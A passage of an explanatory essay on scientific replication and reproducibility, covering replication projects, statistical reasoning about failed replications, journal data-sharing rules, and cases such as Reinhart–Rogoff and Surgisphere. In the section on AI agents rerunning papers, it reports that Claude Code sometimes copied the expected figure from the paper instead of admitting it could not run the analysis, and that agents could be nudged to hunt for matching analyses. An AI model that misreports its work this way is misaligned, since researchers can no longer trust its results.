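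The team then depended on the original authors for help. They were very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments, and one group supplied the exact mouse strains, its tumour cells, its raw data and a detailed protocol. For 32% of the experiments, the authors were no help at all or did not reply. The team needed materials that nobody sold, such as cell lines or antibodies, for 136 experiments, and the authors offered to share them for 94 of these.

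Once the laboratory work began, two-thirds of the protocols needed changes, even though reviewers had approved them, and the laboratories could make only 41% of those changes. *Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project* lists 11 papers whose replications began but were never completed. For four of these papers, the work stopped before producing any result.

Many of these experiments would have lost their standing before anyone knew whether they were right if scientists denied credit to results whose discoverers gave others no means of trying to reproduce them. The experiments came from the most prominent papers in the field, 35 of the 53 from *Nature* family journals.

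*Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) analysed the 50 experiments that the laboratories finished. These experiments covered 158 effects, because one experiment might measure both tumour size and how long the mice survived. Of the 97 positive effects that the team could test for significance, 42 (43%) were significant in the same direction in the replications. If the original estimates had been accurate, about 87% should have been significant. The median effect was 85% smaller than in the original papers.

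Here too, the success rate depended on how success was defined. For the same 97 effects, it was 62% when the original and replication results were pooled, and 18% when the original effect had to lie inside the replication's confidence interval. Errington and colleagues also counted an effect as successful if it passed at least three of five tests, which 40% of the positive effects and 12 of the 15 null effects did.

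Because the project included few null effects, it provides limited evidence about missed discoveries. *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?* (Kane and Kimmelman, 2021) compares laboratory cancer research to a diagnostic machine used to select treatments for trials in patients. The project suggests that this research process selects many treatments based on results that do not replicate. How often it rejects treatments that work is still unknown, and that error could be worse for patients.

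### The Brazilian project

Famous papers may not be typical, since a surprising result is more likely both to become famous and to be wrong. *The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative* (Amaral, Neves and colleagues, 2019) set out to repeat 60 to 100 experiments from ordinary papers by Brazilian scientists, each in three laboratories. The organisers took the experiments from a random sample of articles published between 1998 and 2017 and kept to three common methods: a test of how many cells in a dish are alive, a measurement of gene activity, and a maze that tests anxiety in rodents.

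Using three laboratories for each experiment is an improvement on most replication projects. If one laboratory fails and two succeed, the problem is probably with that laboratory, and if all three fail, incompetence is a less plausible explanation. But the plan was hard to carry out. Amaral and colleagues expected results in 2021, and the project did not release them until 2025. Between 15% and 45% of the experiments replicated, depending on which of five criteria one uses. The original effects were on average about 60% larger than the new ones. Ordinary biomedical papers therefore did no better than the famous cancer papers, at least in one country and with three methods.

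### How many published claims are true

SCORE's pass rate of 49.3% could be far from the share of published claims that are true, because the pass rate also depends on the power of the replications. The table shows what share of claims would have to be true to produce that rate.

| Power of the replications against the true effects | Share of claims that are true |
|---|---|
| 99.6% | 48% |
| 80% | 60% |
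| 65% | 75% |
| 50% | 99% |

The first row uses the median power in SCORE, which assumes that the original effect sizes were right, but most were too large. If the true correlation is 0.10 instead of 0.25, a replication with 545 people has only about 65% power, as in the third row. This is probably too pessimistic, because the median of 0.10 includes claims with no effect, so the real effects should be larger on average. The truth may lie between the first row and the third. The last row is hard to believe, because it can't account for all the replications that were significant in the wrong direction.

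Vu and Faridani reach a similar conclusion using a different method. They estimate that a finding in experimental economics with a p-value of exactly 0.05 has only a 25% chance of replicating in a new sample of the same size, but just a 16% chance of having a true effect close to zero. Most of the expected failures would come from real effects that are smaller than they first looked, in studies too small to detect them reliably.

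These estimates also depend on what counts as true. The claim that walking improves memory is strictly true even if people remember only a twentieth of a word more on average after walking, although nobody would have published the paper for so small an effect. If the claim includes the size of the effect, far fewer than half of SCORE's papers were right.

A false claim can also replicate because the original study and the replication share a flaw, as in the earlier example of walkers who guess what the psychologist hopes to find. Tyner and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but none of these projects measured how often it occurs.

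## How much a failed replication counts against the original

About half of the papers that SCORE tested failed to replicate. A replication can fail for several reasons, only one of which is that the original finding was false, but a strict no-credit rule would treat all of these failures alike.

Suppose another team repeats the invented walking study and finds no significant difference in recall. Walking may do nothing for memory. It may help, but by a quarter of a word instead of 1.1, and the team may have recruited too few students to detect so small a difference. The team may have recruited enough students but drawn an unlucky sample, or it may have botched the test, for instance by reading the words aloud in a room where half the students couldn't hear. Or both teams may have done good work and got different results because their conditions differed. A walk might help students who have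 sat in lectures all day but not students who have just got up.

A reader who sees only the failure has to ask how likely it was under each of these explanations.

### From power to a likelihood ratio

A successful replication with 80% power has a likelihood ratio of 32, because a false claim passes only 2.5% of the time. For any level of power:

- A success favours a real effect by power ÷ 0.025.
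- A failure favours no effect by 0.975 ÷ (1 − power).

Pollanen (2026), in *The Certainty Bound*, derives the same kind of ratio for a first study, but divides by 0.05 because a significant result in either direction counts. Pollanen mainly argues that once researchers reduce their data to "significant" or "not significant", a larger sample can strengthen the evidence only up to a limit. For a replication, that limit is 1 ÷ 0.025, so a success never favours a real effect by more than 40 to 1. A failure has no such limit, since 1 − power can shrink towards zero, but it carries less weight than a success until power reaches 97.5%.

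The median power in SCORE was higher, at 99.6%, but only for effects as large as those the original studies reported. A replication needs about 330 people to have 99.6% power to detect a correlation of 0.25, the median original effect in SCORE. The table shows how much power the same sample has if the true correlation is smaller.

| True correlation | Power | A success favours this effect over none by | A failure favours no effect over this one by |
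|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 99.6% | 40 to 1 | nearly 250 to 1 |
| 0.15 | 78% | 31 to 1 | 4.4 to 1 |
| 0.10 | 44% | 18 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 |
| 0.05 | 15% | 6 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |

A failure here nearly rules out a correlation of 0.25 but is only weak evidence against a correlation of 0.10. A reader who starts at even odds between 0.10 and no effect should still give the effect a 36% chance after a failure, and a 95% chance after a success.

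A failed replication would need about 2,100 people to count as heavily against a correlation of 0.10. With 545 people, the median in SCORE, a failure favours no effect over a correlation of 0.10 by less than 3 to 1.

### The same asymmetry in published findings

Vu and Faridani found the same pattern when they modelled real studies. They based their forecasts of replication on estimates of how large true effects usually are in each field. They made these estimates from the original results alone, after correcting for publication bias.

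With the same estimates, they could calculate the chance that a finding with a given p-value had a "near null" true effect, meaning one so small that a replication of the same size would have less than a 5% chance of success. The table gives this chance for findings with a p-value of exactly 0.05, before and after such a replication.

| Field | Before | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
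| Experimental economics | 16% | 2% | 21% |
| Social science | 76% | 21% | 82% |

In both fields, a failed replication multiplies the odds of a near-null effect by only about 1.4, while a successful one divides them by roughly ten. Psychology shows the same asymmetry. Most of the apparent doubt about the social science findings after a failed replication was already there before it.

Failed replications carry so little weight here because the original studies were small. In experimental economics, a finding needs a p-value below 0.00006 to have an 80% chance of replicating in a sample of the original size, and only 3 of the 18 findings met that standard. Publication bias does not explain this, because it changes how many findings with a given p-value get published but not the share of them that have a real effect behind them.

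The figures apply to replications no larger than the original. Most replicators use more participants, which makes a failure more informative, but the model also leaves out botched replications and changed conditions, which make a failure less informative.

### Small telescopes

If an astronomer reports a new planet seen through a small telescope, and a much larger telescope finds nothing there, the first sighting was probably a mistake. A planet too faint for either telescope might still be there, but the first astronomer could not have seen it. *Small telescopes* (Simonsohn, 2015) applies this reasoning to replications by testing whether the new data rule out any effect the original study could have detected. This separates failures that are merely imprecise from those that count against the original.

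The benchmark is the effect that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting. A summary of *Small Telescopes* gives the rule of thumb that a replication needs about 2.5 times the original sample to have a fair chance of settling the question.

With 200 students, the psychologist in the walking study had a 33% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.65 words. Suppose a second team tests 400 students and finds a difference of 0.3 words, which is not significant. The data are compatible with differences of up to about 0.8 words, so they do not rule out the 0.65-word benchmark, and the failure is inconclusive. If the team had found the same difference with 4,000 students, the upper limit would be below 0.5 words. Walking would then have a real effect, but one so small that the first study had little chance of detecting it, so its significant result owed a lot to luck.

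The test assesses the original study as evidence, so scientists can use it to withdraw credit from a study without declaring its claim false. In SCORE, 69% of papers passed this test, while 49% passed the usual one. Many of the "failures" that Tyner and colleagues found therefore did not rule out an effect the original team could have detected.

### The dispute over the 2015 psychology project

None of this arithmetic allows for replications that were badly done or that changed something important. Gilbert, King and colleagues (2016) attacked the 2015 project mainly on these grounds in *Comment on “Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science”*, and argued that the project's data were consistent with psychology being highly reproducible.

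Some of the replications differed greatly from the original studies. In one original study, Israelis were asked to imagine the consequences of military service, but the replicators asked Americans to imagine the consequences of a honeymoon. Another measured Americans' attitudes towards African-Americans, but the replicators tested Italians.

Gilbert and colleagues estimated how often such changes would make a true effect fail to replicate, using data from Many Labs, in which 36 laboratories had repeated the same 16 studies. They treated each laboratory's result in turn as the "original" and checked whether the other laboratories' results fell within its confidence interval. Only 65.5% did. They concluded that 34 of the 100 replications in the 2015 project would be expected to fail even if every original finding had been true.

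They also found from the project's records that 59.7% of the replications with plans endorsed by the original authors succeeded, compared with 15.4% of the others. The organisers had asked the original authors before each replication whether they endorsed the plan.

Anderson, Bahník and colleagues (2016), including Brian Nosek, who led the 2015 project, objected to the comparison with Many Labs in *Response to Comment on “Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science”*. When two Many Labs laboratories disagreed, the second result was larger than the first about half the time, but in the 2015 project, 83% of the replications gave smaller effects than the originals. This imbalance seems too large for random differences between laboratories to explain.

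 Gilbert and colleagues could still answer that the changes had systematically weakened the effects, so their case came to rest on the endorsement figures.

Anderson and colleagues replied that those figures could also have another explanation, because authors who doubted their own findings may have been less willing to endorse a replication. Of the authors who gave no endorsement, 18 had not replied and 11 had raised concerns. The original authors had also recommended or endorsed the changes in three of Gilbert's six examples, and the Italian replication had succeeded.

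Replicators had rated how closely they followed the original, and these ratings hardly predicted success. But Gilbert, King and colleagues showed in *A Response to the Reply to Our Technical Comment* that the ratings could be generous. In one original study, Stanford students watched a video of other Stanford students discussing admissions there. The replicators showed the same video, in English, to students in Amsterdam and rated their study "virtually identical".

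Gilbert and colleagues also focused on a poor measure, a variation of one of the five that the 2015 project reported. Lakens (2016) called the share of results inside a confidence interval "basically impossible to interpret", because nobody has a reliable benchmark for it.

The project's overall success rate of 36% could not settle the argument either. Wilson and Wixted (2023), in *Credibility in Social and Personality Psychology*, modelled a field in which half of the tested hypotheses are true and the original studies have 50% power. They found that 91% of significant findings would be true but only 58% would replicate, because replications with a nominal power of 92% have an actual power of 63%. If effects also shrink a little when another team adapts the procedure, the replication rate falls to 45%. Pollanen assumes that 10% of tested hypotheses are true and that power is 35%. Only 44%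 of significant findings are then true, and the expected replication rate is 36%. Pollanen's model fits the observed rate better, but both models assume a base rate of true hypotheses that nobody has measured.

### Many Labs 5

Anderson and colleagues suggested testing the objection by revising the unendorsed plans and running the replications again. *Many Labs 5* (Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues, 2020) did this for 10 of the 11 studies whose original authors had raised concerns. Only one of the ten had replicated in 2015.

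Original authors or other experts reviewed a revised procedure for each study before anyone collected data. Several laboratories then ran the revised procedure, the 2015 procedure or both, with 13,955 participants in total. Each version had about 99% power or more to detect the original effect. The table gives the correlations for five of the ten studies, which are four of the six examples in Gilbert's critique and the Stanford video.

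| Main change in the revised version | Original | 2015 procedure | Revised procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans instead of Italians | 0.35 | 0.05 | −0.16 |
| A new scenario in place of the honeymoon | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Students at elite universities instead of online workers | 0.19 | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| Only three-year-olds, and a larger screen | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| A film explaining affirmative action before the Stanford video | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

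Across all ten studies, the median correlation was 0.37 in the originals, 0.04 with the 2015 procedure and 0.05 with the revised one. No effect was significant with the 2015 procedure, and two were significant with the revised one. If the original estimates had been consistent with the new data, about nine of the ten effects should have been significant.

The critics may have been right about the honeymoon, since the new scenario did significantly better, though the effect was still only a third of its original size. In a study of bargaining, the correlation rose from 0.06 to 0.23, but only 119 people took part in the revised version, too few to tell whether the change helped. The two procedures together gave a significant correlation of 0.14, so the Stanford effect may well be real, but the extra film made no visible difference.

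These replications were the most likely to have faults that an expert could spot, and correcting the faults recovered very little. The endorsement figures therefore seem to result more from weak original findings than from poor replications.

### Choices open to replicators

Replicators can also bias a result. Bryan, Yeager and O’Brien (2019), in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate*, argue that journals and colleagues give more attention to failed replications than to successful ones, so replicators have a reason to prefer failure. They call the pursuit of failed replications "null hacking". For example, a replicator can set an unnecessarily strict threshold or adjust for so many other variables that the estimate becomes unstable. Registering the analysis in advance does not prevent this, because a replicator can register those choices too.

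Their main example is a dispute over a failed replication. In 2011 Bryan and other colleagues reported that people were more likely to vote if a survey just before an election asked them about "being a voter" instead of "voting". Alan Gerber and colleagues repeated the experiment with more than 14 times as many people and found no effect. Bryan replied that Gerber's team had chosen the wrong elections. The original experiments took place around a presidential election and a closely watched race for governor, when people might take pride in being voters. Gerber's team had used congressional primaries, nearly half of which had only one candidate.

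Gerber's team then ran a second test in four more prominent elections. Bryan and colleagues reanalysed the data and concluded that the effect had replicated. They admit that they are not impartial, and they tried to limit their own influence by using methods that compare many reasonable analyses. But they also argued for excluding people surveyed more than a day before the election. The original experiments had kept to the last day, but Bryan and colleagues made this argument after the data had been collected. Both sides had choices to make, so a new experiment limited to the final day would be more convincing than another reanalysis.

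Some bad replications are much easier to recognise, because a reader can see the flaw without taking any view on the original claim. One study in the 2015 project compared two wordings of a charity appeal. The original researchers had posted letters to Koreans, and 11.8% of them donated. The replicators sent 771,408 emails around the world, and fewer than 0.002% of recipients donated, at most about 15 people. With so few donors, the replicators could not have found a difference between the wordings even if a large one existed.

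### Smiling with a pen

In 1988 the psychologist Fritz Strack and two colleagues asked people to rate cartoons while holding a pen in their mouths. Some held it between their teeth, which produces something like a smile, and others held it between their lips, which prevents one. Those with the pen between their teeth rated the cartoons 0.82 points funnier on a ten-point scale. The result became a textbook example of "facial feedback", the idea that facial expressions influence feelings.

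In 2016 a group led by Eric-Jan Wagenmakers published a replication from 17 laboratories with 1,894 participants. The average difference was 0.03 points. Strack objected that the laboratories had filmed participants to check that they held the pen properly, and that being watched might have made them pay less attention to their feelings.

Three Israeli psychologists, Tom Noah, Yaacov Schul and Ruth Mayo, tested this objection in 2018 by assigning students at random to a room with or without a camera. They found the effect only without the camera. But their study was small, and the direct comparison between the two rooms was inconclusive.

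A larger group, which included both supporters and sceptics of the idea, then tested 3,878 people in 19 countries. In 2022 the group reported that people felt somewhat happier when they copied a photograph of a smiling face or moved their own faces into a smile. The results for the pen were inconclusive.

The 2016 failure was strong evidence against an effect of 0.82 points from the pen. It was much weaker evidence against facial feedback in general, because the pen may be a poor way of producing it. A rule that denied credit to the 1988 estimate after 2016 would have been right, but one that denied credit to the whole idea would probably have been wrong.

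### When a hidden difference is a prediction

Almost any failed replication could be due to an unnoticed difference from the original study, which limits how much even a very large replication can prove. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that the replicators left out some condition that the effect needs. If the effect is real, a replication with unlimited participants will still fail about 29% of the time. If there is no effect, it will fail 97.5% of the time. A failure is therefore only about 3.3 times as likely when there is no effect as when the effect is real. In general, the limit on this ratio is one divided by the chance of a hidden difference. Replicators can raise the limit by testing the suspected difference, but not by recruiting more participants.

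An objector who wants such a test must say which condition was missing and predict that the effect will return when someone restores it. Strack's objection about the camera met this standard, as did the objections to the honeymoon and to the Italian participants. Many Labs 5 gave a little support to one of the latter two and none to the other. Defenders of cold fusion often blamed the palladium, but they could not say what good palladium was, so a failed cell never counted against their claim.

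The timing of the objection also matters. The authors who raised concerns in the 2015 project did so before they knew the results, so they were not just making excuses for a failure. An objection raised afterwards may still be correct, but it needs a new test, because people can always find some difference between a failed replication and the original.

Many Labs projects have found that differences such as testing people online instead of in person usually matter little. Bryan and colleagues reply that we should expect a difference to matter only if the theory behind the effect predicts that it will. This is reasonable, but it can make the original claim narrower than a reader of the paper might have supposed. If talk of "being a voter" raises turnout only on the eve of a prominent election, a campaign that uses the wording in a quiet primary should not expect it to raise turnout.

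## Journal rules that require data and code

When a replication fails, the two teams can argue about whether the second study repeated the first. A computational reproduction leaves much less room for argument, because the same code and data should give the same numbers. It also takes little enough work that a journal can require it for every paper, as some leading economics journals now do.

### Archives that nobody checked

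In 1933 Ragnar Frisch, the editor of the new journal *Econometrica*, wrote that it would normally publish raw data. *Replications and Research Data* (Hinz and Zigova 2025) found little further progress until 1975, when the *Journal of Political Economy* required authors to share their data with scholars who asked.

The *Journal of Money, Credit and Banking* began collecting authors' data and programs in 1982. William Dewald, Jerry Thursby and Richard Anderson tested its archive and published the results in 1986. *Reproducibility in Management Science* (Fišar, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) recounts that only eight of the first 54 studies came with enough material to attempt a reproduction, and only four of those reproduced without major problems. Dewald and colleagues called inadvertent errors "a commonplace rather than a rare occurrence".

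In 1986, the *American Economic Review* began requiring authors to supply data on request. Two economists later requested data for the empirical articles in the June 1999 issue and could not replicate half of them because the authors sent nothing or incomplete files. From 2005, the journal made posting data and code a condition of publication, but it did not rerun the code. Only 20 of 39 sampled articles from 2006–2008 had complete archives.

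Policies on sharing data and code are now common. Hinz and Zigova found them at 85 of 110 leading journals in economics, business and finance in 2022, and 49 of the 85 made sharing mandatory. They then checked one issue from each of 46 journals with mandatory policies. Every empirical article complied at 22 of these journals, and none did at nine.

*Code-sharing policies are associated with increased reproducibility potential of ecological findings* (Sánchez-Tójar, Bezine and colleagues, 2025) compared ecology articles from 2015–2019 in 14 journals with a code-sharing policy and 12 without one. Authors shared code for 27% of articles in journals with a policy and 4.8% of those in journals without one. They shared all their data and code for only 21% and 2.5%, respectively. The policies probably helped, though authors who would have shared anyway may also prefer journals that ask for code.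 Readers who gave credit only to articles with complete data and code would have denied it to about four-fifths of the articles even in the journals with a policy.

### How a data editor checks a paper

The American Economic Association (AEA), which publishes the *American Economic Review*, appointed the Cornell economist Lars Vilhuber as its first data editor in 2018. His laboratory handles about 400 articles a year, according to the AEA Data Editor's *Impacts of AEA Data Editing*. Undergraduates do almost all the checks, after about 20 hours of training. The LDI Replication Lab's *AEA Jira workflow* describes the procedure:

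1. The journal's editor accepts a paper conditionally. The authors then deposit a replication package, which contains the data, the code and a "README" file of instructions.
2. A student reads the instructions and works out whether an outsider could follow them, obtain all the data and run the code.
3. The student runs the code, which almost always needs some debugging. If it needs too much, the package goes back to the authors.
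4. The student compares the resulting tables and figures with those in the manuscript. They must match to the last decimal unless the README explains why they will not.
5. The data editor accepts the package, accepts it with minor changes, or asks for substantial changes and another full check. In extremely rare cases the problems cast doubt on the results, and the paper may go back to the journal's editor or referees.

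As of 2024, no paper sent back in this last way had been finally rejected. Like the checkers at *Organic Syntheses*, the data editor mostly repairs work instead of screening it out. Authors lose some time, and most papers need at most two rounds. *Assessing Reproducibility in Economics Using Standardized Crowd-sourced Analysis* (Brodeur, Sung and colleagues, 2025) puts the AEA's cost at roughly $750 per paper.

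Many economists use tax records, company accounts or other data that they are not allowed to publish. If their agreement with the data's owner allows it, they can lend the files privately to the AEA Data Editor, who deletes them after the check. Otherwise, someone who already has access to the data may run the code. Under the AEA's *Policy and Protocol on Third-Party Verifications*, this person must have had no part in the research and must disclose any conflicts of interest. They get the code from the data editor, not the author, and follow only the README. Vilhuber (2025) said in *Best Practices for Reproducible Science* that this happens about a dozen times a year.

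Even when nobody else can run the code, the AEA's *Data and Code Availability Policy* requires the authors to publish it, explain how others can apply for the data, and keep a private copy of the data they used. The journal's editor then decides whether to publish the paper. The AEA can therefore credit a result that nobody has rerun, as long as the authors have explained the obstacle. This seems sensible, since a stricter rule would exclude much of the research that uses government records.

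### Management Science before and after its policy

*Management Science*, a leading business journal, began requiring authors to share data and code for papers submitted from June 2019. Its volunteer data editors check that each package is complete but do not try to reproduce the results. Fišar and colleagues recruited 733 researchers to try, using only the packages and without contacting the authors. They compared articles under the policy with articles accepted between January 2018 and April 2019, and counted an article as reproduced if its results matched with at most minor differences.

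| | Before the policy | Under the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Articles in the comparison | 332 | 419 |
| Articles with a package | 40 | 419 |
| Reproduced, as a share of all articles | 7% | 68% |
| Reproduced, as a share of articles with a package | 55% | 68% |
| Reproduced, where the reviewer had the data and could run the software | 76% | 95% |

Most of the improvement came from more authors providing packages. Among articles with a package, the rise from 55% to 68% was not statistically significant. But authors who shared before the policy did so voluntarily and were probably more careful than average, so the comparison may understate how much the policy improved the packages.

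The reviewers failed to reproduce 136 articles under the policy. In 88% of these cases they could not get some of the data, often because it belonged to a company or a subscription service. Different results were a main reason for the failure in only 4%, about five articles. A rule that denied credit to every article the reviewers could not reproduce would have excluded a third of the journal's articles, almost all for reasons unrelated to whether their results were correct.

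The journal encourages authors who can't share data to provide log files, which record the output of their code. The log files agreed with the published results for 60% of the articles that reviewers could not verify. A log file can help catch typing mistakes, but it is still the author's own account of what the code produced.

Even a rerun involves some judgement. When two reviewers checked the same article, they disagreed 14% of the time about whether it was at least largely reproducible. Fišar and colleagues used the more favourable report, arguing that a reviewer's mistake could easily produce a mismatch but would hardly ever produce exactly the published numbers. A successful rerun is therefore very strong evidence that the code produces the published results.

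### Reanalysing 110 papers

The Institute for Replication, which organises large-scale reanalyses, has also tested whether results hold under different choices of method. Brodeur and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, reported on the first 110 papers it reanalysed, 79 in economics and 31 in political science, from 12 leading journals in 2022–2023. Teams reran each paper's code and then tried alternative analyses they considered reasonable. Many did this at one-day events called "replication games", after choosing a paper from a shortlist.

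They reproduced more than 85% of the claims. In the robustness checks, 72% of the statistically significant estimates remained significant in the same direction, and 89% of the insignificant ones remained insignificant. The median effect was 99% of its original size. Estimates lost significance most often when the checks changed how a paper measured its outcome, with only 45% of the significant ones remaining significant.

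These papers were not a random sample, and Brodeur and colleagues suggest that their results may be an optimistic upper bound. Every journal required data and code, and most employed a data editor. Papers with public data were more likely to enter the project, and only 13.6% of teams worked on a paper someone else had assigned to them. In the separate crowd-sourced project that Brodeur and Sung describe, volunteers could reproduce all the key results they examined in only about 30% of economics papers.

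The 72% figure may also be too high for the selected papers, since teams with more coding experience found less robustness. But an estimate can lose significance without being wrong, since it may have been barely significant to begin with, or the alternative analysis may have been worse than the original.

The effect of a no-credit rule depends heavily on where it draws the line. A rule that required all of an article's significant results to hold up in every reanalysis would have accepted only 3.6% of the articles, while one that rejected only articles whose significant results all disappeared would have rejected three.

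Teams also found coding errors in about a quarter of the studies, even though most of the code reproduced the published numbers. Some researchers had duplicated observations on a large scale, and others had mislabelled which people or places received the treatment. Not all the errors changed a paper's conclusions, but a data editor who only compares output with the manuscript could miss them all.

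### SCORE's random sample

SCORE, the DARPA programme that repeated 164 studies with new data, found worse results for research as a whole. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) looked for the data behind a random sample of 600 papers from 2009–2018 and obtained it from the authors for only 24%. Political scientists shared data for over half of their papers, and education researchers for about 3%.

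The team then tested 143 papers, including some for which it had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. It reproduced 54% precisely and 74% at least approximately, which meant getting within 15% of the original statistics and within 0.05 of any p-value. According to the Center for Open Science, analysts reproduced 91% of papers at least approximately when they had the original data and code, but only 38% when they had to rebuild the data. Many of the failures with rebuilt data may be due more to poorly described methods than to wrong results.

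For each of another 100 papers, SCORE gave the data and the research question to at least five independent analysts, who each chose their own method. They reached the original conclusion 74% of the time, no clear conclusion 24% of the time and the opposite conclusion 2% of the time. Effect sizes agreed less well, with only 34% of the reanalyses coming within 0.05 standard deviations of the original estimate.

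SCORE researchers compared the programme's different measures of credibility and found only weak relationships between them. A paper that passes a rerun deserves credit for accurate reporting, but passing adds little to the case that its claim will hold up in new data.

### The Reinhart–Rogoff spreadsheet

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that advanced economies with public debt above 90% of GDP had shrunk by an average of 0.1% a year since the Second World War, while those with less debt had grown by roughly 3–4%. Politicians in Europe and the United States cited the result to argue for cutting public spending.

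Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried and failed to reproduce Reinhart and Rogoff's figures for a class. They sent him their spreadsheet, and in 2013 he published a critique with two of his professors, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin. A formula that should have averaged 20 countries left out five of them, which lowered the growth rate for high-debt countries by 0.3 percentage points. The spreadsheet also omitted several early postwar years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand. Reinhart and Rogoff had also given each country equal weight, regardless of how many years it had spent in high debt. After changing these things, Herndon and his colleagues found average growth of 2.2% for high-debt countries.

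Anyone who recalculated the spreadsheet would have got −0.1% again, so the result was computationally reproducible. Herndon found the mistake by reading the formula.

Reinhart and Rogoff admitted that mistake at once. They said they had not yet had reliable data for the missing years, and they defended their weighting, which mattered more than the formula. In the spreadsheet, Britain had 19 years of high debt with average growth of 2.4%, while New Zealand had a single year, in which its economy shrank by 7.6%. Average growth across the two is −2.6% if each country counts equally and +1.9% if each year does. Weighting countries equally gives New Zealand's one year as much influence as Britain's 19, but weighting years equally treats Britain's 19 successive years as independent evidence. Economists can reasonably disagree about which method is better, and rerunning the calculation cannot settle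 that or show whether debt slows growth or slow growth leads to debt.

The paper appeared in the AEA's *Papers and Proceedings*. The AEA Data Editor still gives articles there only a cursory review.

### How often anyone uses the archives

Herndon had to ask for the spreadsheet. Public archives make that unnecessary, but few people seem to use them for published replications. Hinz and Zigova matched the dates of data policies at their 110 journals with a database of published replications. For each journal, they counted the articles published in each five-year period between 1976 and 2020 that were later replicated, and compared journals with and without a policy. A policy led to about one more replicated article per journal every five years, and almost seven more at the top five economics journals.

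The average is probably somewhat too low, because the typical replication appears six years after the original and many recent articles have not had time to be replicated. Leaving out the last five years doubles the estimate to two. However, replications were already becoming more common at some journals before they made sharing mandatory, so those policies may not explain all of the increase.

For a journal that publishes 50 empirical articles a year, one more replication in five years is one per 250 articles. If Merton was right that scientists behave well because colleagues might check their work, an increase this small gives them little extra reason to be careful. Hinz and Zigova cite two findings consistent with this. Askarov and colleagues found that data policies reduced only the most extreme test statistics, and Brodeur and colleagues found that the policies had no effect on publication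 bias.

If hardly anyone will open the archive after publication, the data editor's rerun may be the only outside check a paper's code gets. That strengthens the case for checking before publication. It also suggests that data editors should spend some of their time reading the code, at least for papers that governments are likely to act on.

The archives also have uses that a count of published replications leaves out. Graduate students rerun many papers as coursework and never publish the results. Other researchers use the data to test statistical methods. Vilhuber cites Jonathan Roth, who reanalysed published papers to examine a common check on studies of policy changes, and had to exclude 43 papers because he could not get their data.

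### AI agents that rerun papers

Until recently, every such check needed a trained person. *PaperRepro* (2026) notes that reproducing 110 social science papers took 347 researchers. AI agents can now do much of this work.

Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, gave two agents the data and code from 54 papers and asked them to reproduce 221 results. The researchers included only results that had come out identically in three manual runs, plus ten that nobody could reproduce because data or code was missing. Anthropic's Claude Code got 93% of the results right, and every result right for 78% of the papers. The figures for OpenAI's Codex were 62% and 36%. Claude Code fixed problems with missing software and broken file paths without help in every case. In 2024, on a different and broader set of papers, the best agent succeeded on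 only 19% of the hardest tasks.

If a journal had refused every paper for which Claude Code got at least one result wrong, it would have wrongly refused about one in five, so a person would have to check the mismatches. Developers have since released stronger models, so the rate is probably lower now.

When the agents could also read the published paper, they reproduced slightly more results overall, but Claude Code correctly recognised the impossible tasks only 63% of the time, down from 100%. It tended to copy the expected number from the paper instead of reporting that it could not run the analysis. Benveniste's technicians similarly tended to get the results they expected when they knew which tubes contained the antibody. Alizadeh and colleagues also found that subtle changes to the instructions could push agents to search for an analysis that matched the published result.

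*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could reproduce the results of 48 papers without seeing those results or the original code. People had already reproduced all 48. The agents received the data, a description of the methods and empty copies of the tables, and had to write the analysis themselves. The three best agents got the direction of an effect right 85–91% of the time, and the best one came within the original margin of error for over 80% of the estimates.

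Kohler and colleagues traced most of the discrepancies to incomplete descriptions in the papers and fewer to mistakes by the agents. An agent that works this way can therefore detect when the original code does something the paper never mentions, which rerunning that code would not reveal.

Agents could also make robustness checks routine. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) describes a system that receives a dataset, a claim and varying amounts of information about the original method, and writes its own analysis. But five runs of the same model are not equivalent to SCORE's five independent analysts, because the runs may all make the same mistake. Agents also can't on their own overcome the most common obstacle at *Management Science*, which is data that the owner won't let them use.

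## Studies whose data were hidden or invented

A data editor who reruns a paper's code usually can't tell whether the data are real. In three well-known cases, influential people relied on a study before anyone had checked this.

### Surgisphere

In the spring of 2020, many doctors were giving COVID-19 patients the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine without good evidence that it worked. On 22 May Mehra, Desai and colleagues (2020) published *Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19* in the *Lancet*. They reported on 96,032 patients in 671 hospitals, 14,888 of whom had taken hydroxychloroquine or its relative chloroquine, some with an antibiotic. They found no benefit from the drugs and a higher risk of dying in hospital and of developing dangerous heart rhythms among patients who took them. NHS SPS, a British medicines advice service, noted that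 a linked comment had called the study well designed.

The records came from Surgisphere, a Chicago company whose founder, Sapan Desai, was one of the paper's four authors. Three weeks earlier, the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published another study, about heart disease and COVID-19, that was based on Surgisphere's data. Readers could not inspect the data behind either paper.

The *Lancet* paper immediately affected research. The World Health Organization (WHO) paused its hydroxychloroquine trials because of the findings, according to NHS SPS's *Authors retract Lancet study indicating hydroxychloroquine was linked with higher death rates*. France's drug regulator stopped trials there from enrolling new patients. More than 100 clinicians and scientists signed an open letter asking the *Lancet*'s editor for an independent check of the analysis, according to CIDRAP's *Authors retract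 controversial hydroxychloroquine study*.

Desai's three coauthors then commissioned outside reviewers, with his consent, to find out where the data had come from, confirm that the database was complete and repeat the analysis. Surgisphere refused to transfer the full dataset, its client contracts or the full report of an earlier audit, saying this would break client agreements and confidentiality requirements, so the reviewers withdrew. In their retraction notice, Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel (2020) wrote that they could "no longer vouch for the veracity of the primary data sources". They did not say that Surgisphere had invented the data, which they could not have determined without the records.

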